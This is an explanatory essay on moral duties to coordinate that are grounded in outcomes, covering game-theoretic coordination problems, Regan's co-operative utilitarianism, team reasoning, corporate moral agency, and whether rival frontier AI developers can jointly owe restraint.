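# Duties to coordinate grounded in outcomes, and whether they bind competing AI developers

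## What is a duty to coordinate, and what would it mean to ground it in outcomes?

A duty to coordinate is a moral duty to adjust one's conduct to other people's, or to help set up joint action, so that together people do something none of them can do alone. Philosophers have discussed such duties mostly in connection with rescues, poverty and climate change. They disagree about who can have these duties, what the duties require of someone whose partners may never join in, and what grounds them. Some hold that people must coordinate because so much good or harm depends on it, while others ground the duty in promises, rights or fairness.

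Suppose an earthquake has trapped someone alive under a collapsed building, and two strangers reach the site. Neither can shift the rubble alone, but together they can, at little risk to themselves. Krister Bykvist and Karsten Klint Jensen use a fuller version of this case in *Studies in the Ethics of Coordination and Climate Change* (2024), edited by Campbell and Torpman. Most people would say that the strangers ought to free the victim, but neither can do so alone, and it makes little sense to tell people to do what they cannot do. Each stranger can, however, call the other over, take one end of a beam and lift on the count of three. Coordination means fitting one's own acts to someone else's in this way.

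A duty is something a person morally must do, not just something it would be nice to do. Schwenkenbecher, in *The Possibility of Collective Moral Obligations*, separates pro tanto duties, which count in favour of an act but can give way to weightier considerations, from all-out duties, which are what a person must do once every consideration has been weighed. If one of the strangers is carrying a badly bleeding child to hospital, the pro tanto duty to help with the rubble remains, but the child's need for treatment outweighs it.

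The two strangers also form an unstructured group, meaning a set of agents with no shared procedure for making decisions, such as bus passengers or supermarket customers. A company or a state is a group agent because it has a procedure for making decisions and acting on them. Philosophers dispute whether an unstructured group can have duties itself or whether only its members can, but even those who deny that the group has duties usually think its members have a duty to take some account of each other's efforts. Stephanie Collins, who holds this view, defines coordination duties in *Precis of Group Duties*, a summary of a 2019 book, as duties of individuals to act in response to one another with a view to some outcome. Sometimes each person need only watch the others and fit in with what they do. In *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, Björnsson describes strangers on a beach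 who see a swimmer in trouble. One starts wading out, others follow, and each links up with the nearest neighbour to form a human chain, although nobody has agreed to any procedure. At other times the outcome requires a plan or an organisation, and then the duty is to help create one.

Schwenkenbecher starts from a real accident in which a motorcyclist lay under a burning car and ten passers-by lifted it. If the car had been so heavy that all ten were needed, any one of them could have made the rescue fail by walking away. But often more people are present than are needed, and if six could have lifted the car, one person leaving might have changed nothing. Any account that grounds duties in outcomes therefore has to deal with the no-difference problem, which is that the outcome seems to give a person no reason to contribute when their contribution changes nothing.

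### Better results, or a wrong to someone

One explanation of why the two strangers at the collapsed building must act together is that a person will live if they do and die if they do not. Another is that a refusal would wrong somebody. The strangers may have promised each other to search the street as a pair. The victim may have a right to help from whoever is close enough to give it. Or one stranger may be leaving the other to do all the dangerous digging, which divides a shared burden unfairly.

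A duty is outcome-grounded when it exists because of how good or bad the results are, counted impartially, so that a life weighs the same whoever's life it is and whoever is deciding. A duty is agent-relative when it refers back to the person who has it, as in "keep your own promise" or "protect your own child". The idea comes from Thomas Nagel and the term from Derek Parfit, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, which also sets out Nagel's test. Write the reason as a general principle about any person *p* and any act *A*, and see whether *p* turns up in the condition:

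- If *A* will help to free someone from the rubble, then *p* has a reason to do *A*.
- If *A* will keep a promise that *p* made, then *p* has a reason to do *A*.

The condition about the rubble does not mention *p*, so the reason is agent-neutral, and anyone who can help has it. The condition about promises does mention *p*, so that reason is agent-relative. In Parfit's terms, an agent-neutral morality gives everyone the same aims, while an agent-relative one gives different people different aims, such as each parent's aim of looking after their own children. Parfit's formulation is more useful for questions about coordination, because people can fail each other in quite different ways depending on whether they share an aim.

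In an ordinary rescue, both kinds of reason favour lifting the beam, so it is easy to overlook which one the duty rests on. They can conflict if the case changes slightly. If there were a second building with five people under it, and one of the strangers had promised the single victim's family to go to that victim first, going to the five first could save more lives but would break the promise. The two kinds of reason also conflict if I can prevent two strangers from breaking equally serious promises only by breaking one of my own. I should break it if what matters is that people in general break fewer promises, but not if my aim is to keep my word. The two kinds of duty can also end at different times. A duty that rested on the victim's survival ends once a fire crew has the victim out, but a promise to stay until nightfall may still bind.

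Fairness is harder to classify. Someone might count an unfair division of labour as a bad part of the outcome, to be weighed alongside deaths and injuries. Fairness can then be part of an outcome-grounded duty, as long as the same unfairness counts equally no matter who suffers it. But an outcome-grounded duty cannot require me to avoid treating someone unfairly when avoiding it would lead to more unfairness overall.

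An outcome-grounded duty depends only on the premise that results matter, and sometimes matter enough to require something of people. People can accept this premise without being consequentialists, who think results alone settle which acts are right. Bykvist and Klint Jensen point out that even deontologists, who think some acts are wrong however much good they would do, can accept that things have impartial value. Schwenkenbecher lets each moral theory define the "morally best" joint option, which for a Kantian may be the one that respects somebody's autonomy. Almost any moral theory could accept that account, but it is broader than an outcome-grounded duty, which requires ranking the options by their results.

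Vuko Andrić, in Campbell and Torpman's volume, doubts that the value of a joint act is a good starting point. Some joint acts would be best but go beyond what duty demands. Rule consequentialists judge acts by the rules whose general adoption would have the best consequences, so for them the best act on a given occasion need not be the right one, and Kantians usually take the right to come before the good. Andrić also observes that it may be important for a group to save people from starvation but more important not to do it by fraud. These objections are serious for the claim that we must do together whatever would be best for us to do together, but much less serious for a pro tanto duty. The strangers can have a real duty to free the victim that gives way if the lift would probably kill them, or if the only jack within reach is holding up a wall over somebody else.

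### Three kinds of coordination problem

Game theorists use payoff tables to study choices whose results depend on what others choose. One party, A, picks a row and the other, B, picks a column. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's. A payoff may represent how well that party does by its own standards, or how good the whole result is, counted impartially, and the same situation can look entirely different under the two readings. In the first two tables, the paired numbers represent self-interest. The number in brackets is their sum, which only roughly measures impartial value because it leaves out everyone except A and B.

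In a prisoner's dilemma each party does better by not cooperating whatever the other does, yet both do worse than if both had cooperated. The name comes from a story about two prisoners, each of whom gains by confessing, although both would get off more lightly if both kept silent. Bykvist and Klint Jensen give these numbers:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 (8) | 0, 5 (5) |
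| **A defects** | 5, 0 (5) | 3, 3 (6) |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 4 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 3 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. B faces the same payoffs, so two self-interested parties both defect and get 3 each, when they could have had 4 each by cooperating. To coordinate, both must give up the gain from defecting. Each could still make that gain even if it were certain the other would cooperate, so better information does not help. Self-interested parties need a change in the situation, such as an enforceable agreement or repeated dealings in which each can punish the other for defecting.

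An assurance game differs in one respect: each party does best by cooperating if the other will. The standard story has two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare apiece, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives it these payoffs:

| Assurance game | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 (8) | 0, 3 (3) |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 (3) | 3, 3 (6) |

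Each hunter's only reason to chase a hare is fear that the other won't come for the stag. A hare is worth a certain 3, and the stag is worth 4 only if B comes too, so A should hunt the stag only if the chance that B will come is greater than three in four. Coordinating means giving each other good grounds for trust, and talk may not provide them. In *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, Gold and Colman (2018) recount Robert Aumann's argument about a version in which a hunter who chases a hare gets 8 if the other hunts the stag and 7 if both chase hares. Each hunter then wants the other to hunt the stag regardless of their own plans, so each will say "let's hunt stag" whether or not they mean it, and the statement carries no information about what they will do.

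In a hi-lo case parties with the same aim can settle on either of two stable combinations of acts, one plainly better than the other. Return to the earthquake, with five people under one building and one person under another some distance away. There is time for only one rescue, each rescue takes both strangers, and their radios are dead. Each cell now needs only one number, the number of lives saved:

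| Hi-lo case | B goes to the five | B goes to the one |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes to the five** | 5 | 0 |
| **A goes to the one** | 0 | 1 |

Neither self-interest nor distrust of the other's motives plays any part in this table. The two people coordinate by going to the same building, and they coordinate well only if it is the right one. But if both have gone to the single victim, neither can improve the outcome by leaving on their own. Donald Regan used this possibility in a well-known challenge to the view that each person should simply do the act with the best results. States can face choices with the same structure. Bykvist and Klint Jensen imagine two neighbouring countries threatened by the sea, each of which can build a seawall or relocate its coastal population. It is best if both build, but if only one does, the water comes round through the other's coast and the money spent on the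 wall is wasted.

Gold and Colman report that in experiments on the hi-lo case, virtually everyone picks the better option. They explain this by team reasoning, which others call we-reasoning. People who reason this way first ask what *we* should do and then do their part, instead of asking what is best for them individually given what others will do. Someone who asks only the individual question gets stuck, since A and B each have reason to head for the five only if the other will.

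People who cared enough about one another would escape only one of the three problems, the prisoner's dilemma. Two parties who rank results by a single common standard cannot be in one. If defecting always improved the result by that standard, then starting from mutual cooperation, one party's defection would improve the result and the other's would improve it again. Mutual defection would then be better than mutual cooperation, but in a prisoner's dilemma it is worse by definition. A prisoner's dilemma therefore requires parties with different aims, although the aims need not be selfish, since two parents who are each devoted to their own child can be in one.

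Which game replaces the dilemma depends on the payoffs. If both parties care about the bracketed totals in the prisoner's dilemma table, the game becomes a hi-lo case, with a total of 8 if both cooperate, 6 if both defect and 5 if they split. The assurance game also becomes a hi-lo case, with totals of 8, 6 and 3. Further concern for others doesn't help the players choose in a hi-lo case. Gold and Colman let each player give some weight λ to their own payoff and the remaining 1 − λ to the other's, but the two payoffs in each cell of a hi-lo case are equal, so any such weighting leaves them unchanged.

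Impartial concern does change how confident a party must be that the other will cooperate before it should cooperate too. In the prisoner's dilemma table, a self-interested A should defect however likely B is to cooperate, but if A wants the highest total payoff, it should cooperate if the chance that B cooperates is above one in four. In the assurance game, the same change of aim lowers the required chance from three in four to three in eight.

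Other prisoner's dilemmas do not become hi-lo cases. In the version that the political scientist Robert Axelrod made standard, a lone defector still gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0, but mutual cooperation gives each party 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. The totals are 6 if both cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does, so an impartial party should cooperate whatever the other does. If B defects, A loses 1 by cooperating and B gains 4, whereas in Bykvist and Klint Jensen's version A loses 3 and B gains only 2. Cooperating alone raises the total if the payoff from mutual defection is below the average of the lone defector's and the lone cooperator's payoffs, and lowers it if that payoff is above the average. A self-interested party does better by defecting in both dilemmas. But the difference matters a great deal for an outcome-grounded duty, because restraint by one party does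 good by itself in Axelrod's version, while in Bykvist and Klint Jensen's it does harm unless the other party joins in.

### The Ethics of Coordination project

The most direct attempt to justify duties of this kind is a research project that Bykvist leads at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, running from 2023 to 2026. *Ethics of coordination* (Bykvist 2022), the project's grant description, begins with the quarrels over "flight shame" and "meat shame". Bykvist takes these to show that there is no convincing account of who has a duty to do exactly what about climate change. The underlying difficulty is what the project calls a collective harm problem, in which many people together cause serious harm although each person's contribution is tiny.

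The Institute for Futures Studies' *Ethics of coordination* lists three questions: how to justify an ethics of coordination in theory, what individuals must do about climate change on their own, and what individuals and states must do to coordinate with others. The hope is that one approach will cover both individual and collective duties and then apply to collective harm problems generally. Not all the contributors expect morality to produce coordination. Mark Budolfson argues in the 2024 volume that even if disaster will follow when everyone acts in a certain way, this does not settle whether any one person may do so.

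The volume's applied papers deal with climate change and poverty, not AI, but rival AI developers look like a candidate case. A frontier developer, meaning a company building the most capable AI models of its time, can test a model for longer or delay its release. If it does so alone, it may lose customers and staff to its competitors while the public stays exposed to whatever they release. If restraint across the industry would prevent serious harm, the developers can achieve it only together. Each developer is a group agent, but the set of them is as unstructured as the strangers on the beach. A developer may respond with the replaceability claim, that if it holds back, another will build the same thing anyway. This is like a stranger correctly saying that one person cannot move the rubble, which gives that stranger all the more reason to shout for help. The analogy with the rescue is incomplete,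 though. It is far from obvious which of the three tables, if any, describes competition in AI. There are also only a handful of frontier developers, so one company's choice may matter far more than one passenger's flight. And most of the people who stand to gain or lose from what the developers build are not parties to the game, so the sum of the developers' own payoffs would be a very poor guide to which result is best.

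## Can agents who each do their best still fail together?

Two rescuers who meet at the building with one victim have left five people to die elsewhere, yet neither could have saved more by leaving alone. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, used an abstract version of this predicament to test act utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if and only if no other act open to the agent would have better consequences. The only agents are Whiff and Poof. Each has a button to push or leave alone, and neither can influence the other. The numbers measure how good the resulting state of the world is, counted impartially:

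| Regan's case | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

Under act utilitarianism, what Whiff must do depends on what Poof does. If Poof pushes, Whiff must push, because pushing produces 10 and not pushing produces 0. If Poof does not push, Whiff must not push, because pushing produces 0 and not pushing produces 6. The same holds for Poof. So if neither pushes, each has done everything act utilitarianism requires given what the other did, yet the outcome is 4 units worse than if both had pushed.

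They would also both have acted rightly by pushing. Regan calls act utilitarianism "indeterminate" because the members of a group can all satisfy it in more than one way, and some of those ways have worse results than others. One of them always produces the best joint result, because if any member could improve on that result by acting differently, it would not be the best. So every member must act rightly for the group to do its best, but their acting rightly doesn't guarantee that it will.

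Many people's first reaction is that Whiff and Poof should obviously both push. The philosopher J. L. Mackie defended act utilitarianism in roughly this way, arguing that rational, informed people of goodwill who are on the same side will choose the best combination of acts. Regan agrees that both should obviously push, but denies that this follows from act utilitarianism. The theory judges acts by their actual circumstances, so if Poof does not push, Whiff acts rightly by not pushing, whatever Whiff could reasonably have expected.

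Two agents in identical positions may have to act differently to do their best. Regan shows this by changing the numbers, so that the result is worth 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one pushes and 0 if neither does. Agents who act alike then get 3 at most. So it doesn't help either to argue that agents in identical positions must have identical duties, and that pushing is the best thing for both to do.

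### What a theory of individual acts cannot guarantee

Someone who thinks morality is about results may want a moral theory to guarantee two things: that anyone who follows it produces the best result they can, given what everyone else does, and that if everyone follows it, they together produce the best result they can. Act utilitarianism guarantees only the first. A rule of always pushing in cases like this guarantees only the second, because if Poof is not going to push, Whiff brings about 0 by following the rule and would bring about 6 by not pushing.

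Regan proves that no theory can give both guarantees if it judges agents only by which act they choose from a list such as "push" and "don't push". The proof is short:

1. Take any theory of this kind that gives the individual guarantee, and suppose that Poof does not push.
2. The theory must allow Whiff at least one of the two acts. It cannot allow pushing, which would bring about 0 when 6 was available. So it allows not pushing, and Whiff satisfies the theory completely by not pushing.
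3. By the same reasoning, if Whiff does not push, Poof satisfies the theory by not pushing.
4. So when neither pushes, both satisfy the theory, and the result is 6. The theory does not give the collective guarantee.

Even if Whiff and Poof each had a flawless method for working out what act utilitarianism requires, they could still end up with 6. Each could correctly conclude that not pushing is right, given what the other is doing.

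Regan points out that there are silly ways round the proof. We could tell each agent to push if the other pushes, and otherwise to refrain while moving a finger further from the button than the other. If both refrain, they cannot each move a finger further than the other, so they can both obey only by pushing. Regan's own theory also needs a demand that the two agents cannot both meet at the worse result, but it must be one that makes moral sense.

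Regan calls the theory co-operative utilitarianism. Each agent should be willing to join in producing the best result, find out who else is willing and understands the situation, and work out how everybody else will behave. The agent should then identify the best plan for the willing group, given what the rest will do, and do their part in it. If Poof is selfish and will not push, Whiff recognises this and does not push either, as act utilitarianism would also require. If both follow the theory, each recognises the other as a partner and both push, so they cannot end up with 6. Regan claims that any number of followers will do the best they can as a group, given what the others do.

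This makes co-operation depend on motives and beliefs as well as acts. If Whiff and Poof each push for selfish reasons, mistakenly believing that it will benefit them personally, they produce the outcome worth 10 but have not co-operated. Each must want the best result, know that the other does, know that the other knows this, and so on, although Regan requires only a few correct beliefs at the lower levels and no false ones at the higher levels. The account also appears circular, because whether Whiff has a partner depends on whether Poof has identified one. Jonathan Harrison had dismissed a similar idea from the economist Roy Harrod as circular or self-contradictory, and Regan spends two difficult chapters answering the charge. According to Krister Bykvist and Karsten Klint Jensen, in Campbell and Torpman's volume, nobody else has taken up Regan's procedure, though many have accepted that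 a solution must involve more than the list of acts.

### Parents who each put their own child first

Whiff and Poof fail although they want the same thing. In *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?* (1979) and *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit discusses people who fail because morality itself gives them different aims. Suppose two parents cannot communicate, and each can save either their own child from some harm or the other's child from a greater harm. Whatever the other parent does, each parent's own child will be better off if that parent saves them. But if both parents do this, both children suffer the greater harm, when they would have suffered only the lesser one if each parent had saved the other's child.

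Each parent has successfully followed the principle of putting their own child first, and each child is worse protected as a result. Parfit calls a theory directly collectively self-defeating when, if everyone successfully follows it, they cause the aims it gives them to be achieved less well than if nobody had. This can happen without anyone making a mistake or being weak-willed. It can also happen outside parenthood. If each of us can either carry out some of our own duties or help others carry out more of theirs, we may all carry out fewer by giving priority to our own.

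In a prisoner's dilemma, self-interest is self-defeating in the same way, but Parfit thinks this is no objection to it as a theory of what is rational for one person. A moral theory is supposed to cover what we all ought to do, so this defence is not open to it. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, reports Parfit's verdict that self-interest, consequentialism and common-sense morality are each self-defeating in some way, but only common-sense morality "fails in its own terms". Parfit concludes that people who believe in common-sense morality must revise it towards impartial aims.

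If the two parents care equally about both children, each saves the other's child from the greater harm and the problem disappears. Parfit argues more generally that a theory that gives everybody the same aim cannot be directly self-defeating, because if our acts achieve that aim as well as possible, we must all be following the theory successfully. This is true, but Regan makes the same point about act utilitarianism when he says that everybody acts rightly in the best joint result. It does not rule out worse results in which everybody also acts rightly. Parfit knew about such cases and treated them as a lesser failing, since the theory directs people neither towards the best result nor away from it.

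### Budolfson's counterexamples

Mark Budolfson, also in Campbell and Torpman's volume, argues that impartial morality can direct people away from the best result. In one case, we are caught in a stampede, and some of us will be hurt unless everyone stops. Clearly, not everyone will stop, and anyone who stops alone will be badly injured without helping anybody. So each of us should keep running, even though it would be better if everyone stopped.

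Suppose a thousand people in isolation booths must each choose A or B. If all choose A, each receives 99 units of good, and if all choose B, each receives 100. If the choices are mixed, those who chose A receive 10 and those who chose B lose 100,000. Everyone knows all of this. Budolfson thinks that each person must choose A from every interesting moral point of view, because A is much less risky and everyone can predict that the others will see this. They then all do what morality requires, and each receives 99 units instead of 100.

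But A is safe only for the person who chooses it. If the other 999 people choose B, one person who chooses A makes each of them lose 100,000 units. An impartial person, who counts those losses, should choose B if the chance that all the others will choose B is above about 0.2 per cent, whereas a purely self-interested person should do so only if that chance is above 99.9 per cent. From an impartial point of view, the case for A therefore rests almost entirely on each person's being practically certain that somebody else will choose A. If they could instead be certain that everyone else would choose B, B would be right. Like the stampede, this is a hi-lo case in which the group has ended up in the worse of two stable combinations, and Parfit had already set such cases aside.

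Budolfson has a good reply, which is that a moral theory has to guide people before they choose, on the evidence they have. If the evidence is that the others will choose A, each person following the theory should choose A. It doesn't help them to learn afterwards that they would also have been following the theory if they had all chosen B. Parfit's defence works if we judge people by how things turn out given what the others actually did, but if we judge them by what they had reason to expect, people who share an aim can still each make choices that lead to a result they all know to be worse.

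A variation on the booths is harder to answer. The payoffs stay the same, except that if exactly one person chooses A, everyone receives 101. Now A is the better choice whether all the others choose A or all the others choose B. B is better only if exactly one other person chooses A, and people who all reason alike have no grounds for expecting that. So they all choose A and receive 99. They would have done better, receiving 100, if they had all chosen B, yet each would then have acted wrongly, because each could have raised the figure to 101 by switching alone. Parfit can still say that everybody acts rightly in the best result, where each receives 101, but a thousand people in separate booths have no way of deciding which of them should choose A. They lose only a unit or two each here, but the loss could be larger in a case with the same structure.

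In a third case, everyone on Earth, again in isolation, has to name a number while looking at a neon sign that reads "One Million". If all the numbers match, everyone's standard of living rises by a millionth of that number in dollars. Otherwise, everyone becomes dramatically poorer. Budolfson says that each person should name one million, and so gain a dollar, even though a quadrillion would have brought everyone a billion dollars. Since there is no largest number, no answer is best for everybody. People need something else to single out one combination, and here only the sign does. For Whiff and Poof, by contrast, one combination is best, and we-reasoning turns this into a reason to act.

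### Asking what we ought to do

In *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, Blomberg and Petersson use a case with the same structure as the two-building rescue. Two neighbours, Agnetha and Benny, can save two children in one room of a burning building or one child in another. Like the rescuers, Agnetha cannot reach an answer if she asks only what she herself ought to do.

Agnetha cannot justify going to the two children by assuming that Benny is equally likely to choose either room. On that assumption, going to the two saves one child on average and going to the single child saves half a child, so she should go to the two. But if Benny reasons in the same way, Agnetha knows that he will go to the two, so the odds are not equal. As Blomberg and Petersson say, she cannot start from a probability of 50 per cent and validly conclude from it that the probability is higher. The assumption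 also gives odd advice in other cases. If a hare is worth 2 to a hunter, a shared stag 3 and a solitary stag hunt nothing, equal odds favour the hare by 2 to 1.5, even though both hunters would do better sharing the stag. Nor can Agnetha choose the larger rescue because it stands out, since the smaller one also stands out, as the worse of the two that would work.

Agnetha can use we-reasoning without first predicting what Benny will do. She considers what they should do as a pair, sees that they should save the two children, and runs to the children's room. If Benny reasons the same way, the two children live.

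She may not be able to count on this. The economist Michael Bacharach, who developed this model, thought that people take up a group's standpoint because the situation prompts them to, not by choice. He thought this happens especially when each depends heavily on the other, although Blomberg and Petersson know of no experiment that has tested whether such dependence has this effect. They compare taking up a group's standpoint to remembering a promise. People can't remember something simply by deciding to, but the duty to keep a promise presupposes that they can remember it.

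On their account, several people have an obligation together to do something if and only if:

- doing it would bring about the morally best available result;
- they are jointly able to do it in the circumstances;
- each is able to take up the group's standpoint there, to reason about what the group ought to do, and to see this as something they could do together.

These conditions don't require anyone to use the ability. Schwenkenbecher, whose account is otherwise close to Blomberg and Petersson's, thinks the individuals must also have reason to engage in we-reasoning, which Blomberg and Petersson reject. Suppose Agnetha and Benny each know that the other is too weak-willed to go to the two children. It would then be pointless for either to run there alone, and neither is obligated to do so. Yet it still seems that the two of them together ought to save the children, and that they are jointly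 to blame if the children die.

That seems right about the blame, but it leaves a collective obligation that neither of them has to act on. Blomberg and Petersson accept that each has a pro tanto duty to help if the other will, and perhaps an individual duty to try to persuade the other if there is a reasonable chance of success. These duties are more useful for deciding what Agnetha should do tonight than the one she shares with Benny. Blomberg and Petersson are also "somewhat sceptical" that accounts built on small cases like this one apply to large ones, such as the world's affluent people slowing global warming, where people cannot identify the relevant others and no one person's help is strictly necessary.

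### Has the cooperative stance changed the case?

Bykvist and Klint Jensen group Regan's willingness to join in and Schwenkenbecher's we-reasoning with several other proposals as ways of taking a "cooperative stance". They object that adding such a stance to the original case replaces it with a different one. In Regan's case, each agent could only push or not push, and neither could affect the other. Someone who takes the stance is disposed to push if the other does, so their choice is no longer independent, and a solution to the new case may not solve the old one. The objection is strongest when the stance involves something physical, such as sending a signal. Bykvist and Klint Jensen leave open whether a purely mental step was already available in the original case.

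They then show that the stance may not help even in the new case. Suppose that neither agent takes it, neither pushes, and neither could have won the other over. If Whiff had taken the stance, Poof would still not have pushed, and Whiff could have reached 6 at best, so Whiff did no worse by refusing. The order of events can matter too. Suppose Whiff is cooperative and has to choose first, knowing that Poof will not push whatever happens. Whiff does not push. Poof then does best by not pushing, which yields 6 rather than 0. Both have done the best they could, and one was willing to cooperate, but they still end up with 6.

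An agent's willingness to cooperate raises the outcome from 6 to 10 only if it changes what the other agent does. This is awkward for Regan's theory, which holds that both agents have failed in their duty if neither was willing, even where one agent's willingness would have achieved nothing. In that case, the duty cannot be grounded in the results of that agent's willingness. Bykvist and Klint Jensen consider treating willingness as good in itself and adding some value for it to the outcome. They find that this can break the tie in favour of willingness but does not guarantee the best joint result. It also grounds the duty at least partly in something other than the good that coordination secures.

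The problem is worse because signalling, deliberating and checking on other people take time and effort. Suppose each agent who takes the stance reduces the value of the result by 1 unit. The result is then worth 8 when both take it and push, 9 when only one takes it and both push, and 10 when both simply push. The best pattern is therefore one in which nobody takes the stance. If Poof is going to refuse regardless, Whiff gets 5 by taking the stance and 6 by not taking it. Regan had seen that using a decision procedure can itself make the outcome worse, but he left such effects out when defining what a theory must achieve, arguing that they weaken the case for co-operative utilitarianism only slightly.

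The objection defeats the claim that everyone must always take the stance, but it does not show that the losses involved remove the duty when the stance would work. Suppose Whiff and Poof would otherwise get 6, and Whiff can persuade Poof to cooperate at a loss of 1 unit to each of them. The result is then 8. On these figures, Whiff should make the effort as long as each loses less than 2 units.

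### Recent multi-agent versions of consequentialism

Some consequentialists would rather repair the theory than add an attitude to it. Baum (2025), in *Doing Wrong with Others*, starts from the idea that if everyone acts rightly, they are guaranteed to produce the best result they could together. Fred Feldman called this the principle of moral harmony, and Jeremy Bentham thought something close to it was practically a tautology. Baum traces the difficulty to the fact that the consequences of one person's act often depend on what others do, and so may not be settled when the person acts. A theory for many agents needs a way to assess such acts. Baum considers several, including adding up the values of an act's possible results, looking only at the best of them, taking an expected value, and comparing the worst cases.

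These methods rank the options differently. In Regan's original case, pushing can lead to 10 or 0 and not pushing to 6 or 0. Pushing ranks higher if we add up the values, look only at the best result, or calculate expected value by treating the other agent's acts as equally likely. The two options tie if we compare their worst results. So some rules for individuals would lead Whiff and Poof to 10 without any we-reasoning. This does not refute Regan's proof, because following these rules does not preserve the individual guarantee. If Poof does not push, a Whiff who follows one of them and pushes brings about 0.

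They can also fail collectively. Suppose that it would be a disaster, worth −100, if Whiff pushed alone, and that the other three results stay the same. If each adds up the values of the possible results of each option, Whiff should not push (6 against −90) and Poof should push (10 against −94). Together they bring about 0, which is worse than if both had pushed or neither had. If each looks only at the best possible result, they both push and get 10, but they risk −100 if Poof fails to push. Baum concludes that an improved act consequentialism can guarantee the best joint result in a broad class of cases but not in another important class, and does not think this failure is fatal to the theory.

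Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our “Best”?*, makes a more radical change, arguing that even someone with purely utilitarian premises should reject act utilitarianism as a complete account of moral reasons, because people who frame their options collectively can reach better outcomes than strict act utilitarians can. Baum keeps a single kind of reason and looks for a better way of assessing acts, but Hayward proposes a dualist view on which individual reasons and "team-reasons" are both fundamental. This view explains very well why Whiff and Poof have something to regret when they end up with 6. It is less clear what it implies for Whiff when Poof is not going to push, since pushing, which is Whiff's part in the best plan, would then turn 6 into 0.

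### What the better result gives each agent reason to do

Regan's case, in which neither agent can influence the other, exposes a gap in theories of individual action. Both agents satisfy act utilitarianism, so neither has acted wrongly by that theory's standard, yet together they produce 4 fewer units of value than they could have. This shortfall supports only a conditional reason for Whiff, to push if Poof will. Regan, Hayward, and Blomberg and Petersson all add requirements whose content comes from the better joint result. Those requirements need more support than the premise that results matter, because an agent in Whiff's position may be unable to improve the result by complying. Hayward would answer that a utilitarian has no good reason to treat the individual's point of view as the only one that counts. That may be so, but the collective point of view yields a plan for two people,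 and Whiff can carry out only one part of it.

In most real cases the parties can do more than push or not push. They can ask, make an offer, commit themselves first, or pay for a way of checking on each other. One party's action can then raise the outcome from 6 to 10, and even an act utilitarian has to count that gain. Suppose again that each agent's effort reduces the total by 1 unit, and that Whiff cannot be sure of winning Poof over. Success brings 8, failure brings 5, and doing nothing brings 6, so Whiff should try if the chance of success is better than one in three. The better joint result therefore gives Whiff a reason to try before Poof has agreed to anything, and this reason grows with the possible gain and the likelihood that Poof will respond.

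## Can a company, or a set of rival companies, owe a duty?

Whiff and Poof can each understand a reason to push a button and act on it. Philosophers disagree about whether companies, such as frontier AI developers, can do the same. If they can't, a duty to coordinate could fall only on directors, staff and shareholders, few of whom could slow a company down alone. Philosophers also disagree about whether several companies can owe a duty together. The developers have no joint board or common plan, so perhaps only each developer separately can have a duty, even though it sounds natural to say that they ought to slow down together.

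### How a company could be a moral agent

Peter French argued in the 1980s that a group can have obligations only if it has a formal structure for making decisions, as a business corporation does. Christian List and Philip Pettit later developed a related view. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, first argues that a company is an agent. An agent has states that work as beliefs and goals, and it can act on the two together. Economists explain what firms do by attributing beliefs and goals to them, and theorists of international relations often modelled the Cold War as a game between two players, the United States and the Soviet Union. If nobody can explain what an organisation does without treating it as an agent, that is a provisional reason to believe it is one, much as physicists have reason to believe in gravity because their explanations need it. Pedestrians on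 a street fail this test, as do workers on strike, who act together but remain separate agents.

Many animals are agents but have no duties, so being an agent is not enough for having them. List thinks an agent is fit to be held responsible only if it can judge right and wrong and respond to that judgement, has reasonable access to the relevant information, and controls its choice. Many companies have compliance departments and ethics committees to make such judgements. Pettit calls organisations like these "conversable", meaning that outsiders can challenge their actions with moral reasons and get reasons back. If a researcher showed a developer that its new model helped people make poisons, the developer could refer the finding to a safety committee, postpone the release and explain why.

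Collins (2019), in *The Tripartite Model*, the first chapter of the book *Group Duties*, sets a low bar. Almost any group that makes decisions by a common procedure can have duties, provided that it meets three conditions:

- Its members are committed to abiding by the results, at least unless something weightier intervenes.
- The procedure draws on what the members say and do, but works differently from the way any of them decides for themselves.
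- The members carry out the decisions through acts that also count as the group's.

A biology teacher meets the last condition if she doubts evolution but teaches it because the state requires it. So does an engineer who thinks a safety test is pointless but runs it because the company has decided to.

### Doubts about corporate duties

One objection is that a company's decisions are simply its members' decisions. But the members' opinions may not settle what the company does. Suppose three directors agree that they should release a model only if the tests cover the main dangers and the safeguards work:

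| | Do the tests cover the main dangers? | Do the safeguards work? | Release the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Director 1** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Director 2** | Yes | No | No |
| **Director 3** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

If they vote on each question separately and release the model when both answers are yes, it gets released, although two of the three think it shouldn't be. If they vote directly on the release, they hold the model back. Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, uses Pettit's work on such cases to argue that we need to know how a group decides in order to explain what it does, against Torbjörn Tännsjö's suggestion that a list of the members' beliefs and desires is enough for any set of people. A group can even settle on something that no member wants, as in Collins's example of three friends who each try to please the others,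 all guess wrongly, and end up having pizza.

But a voting rule does not give a company any grasp of right and wrong. The company's moral judgements presumably come from its staff, and a critic might say that they are not the company's own. List replies that it doesn't matter how an organisation comes to respond to moral reasons, as long as it does. This seems the right test for outcome-grounded duties, since a reason that persuades the safety committee can change what the company releases, and so what happens to people.

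Some philosophers argue that companies can be responsible by pointing to harms that individual responsibility doesn't fully cover. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, yet according to List nobody bore legal responsibility in proportion to the disaster. Holding the company responsible would have filled the gap. But a hurricane can also do great damage for which few people are responsible, and we don't conclude that the hurricane is responsible. As List recognises, the gap gives us a reason to want companies to be moral agents, but the evidence that they are must come from what they can do.

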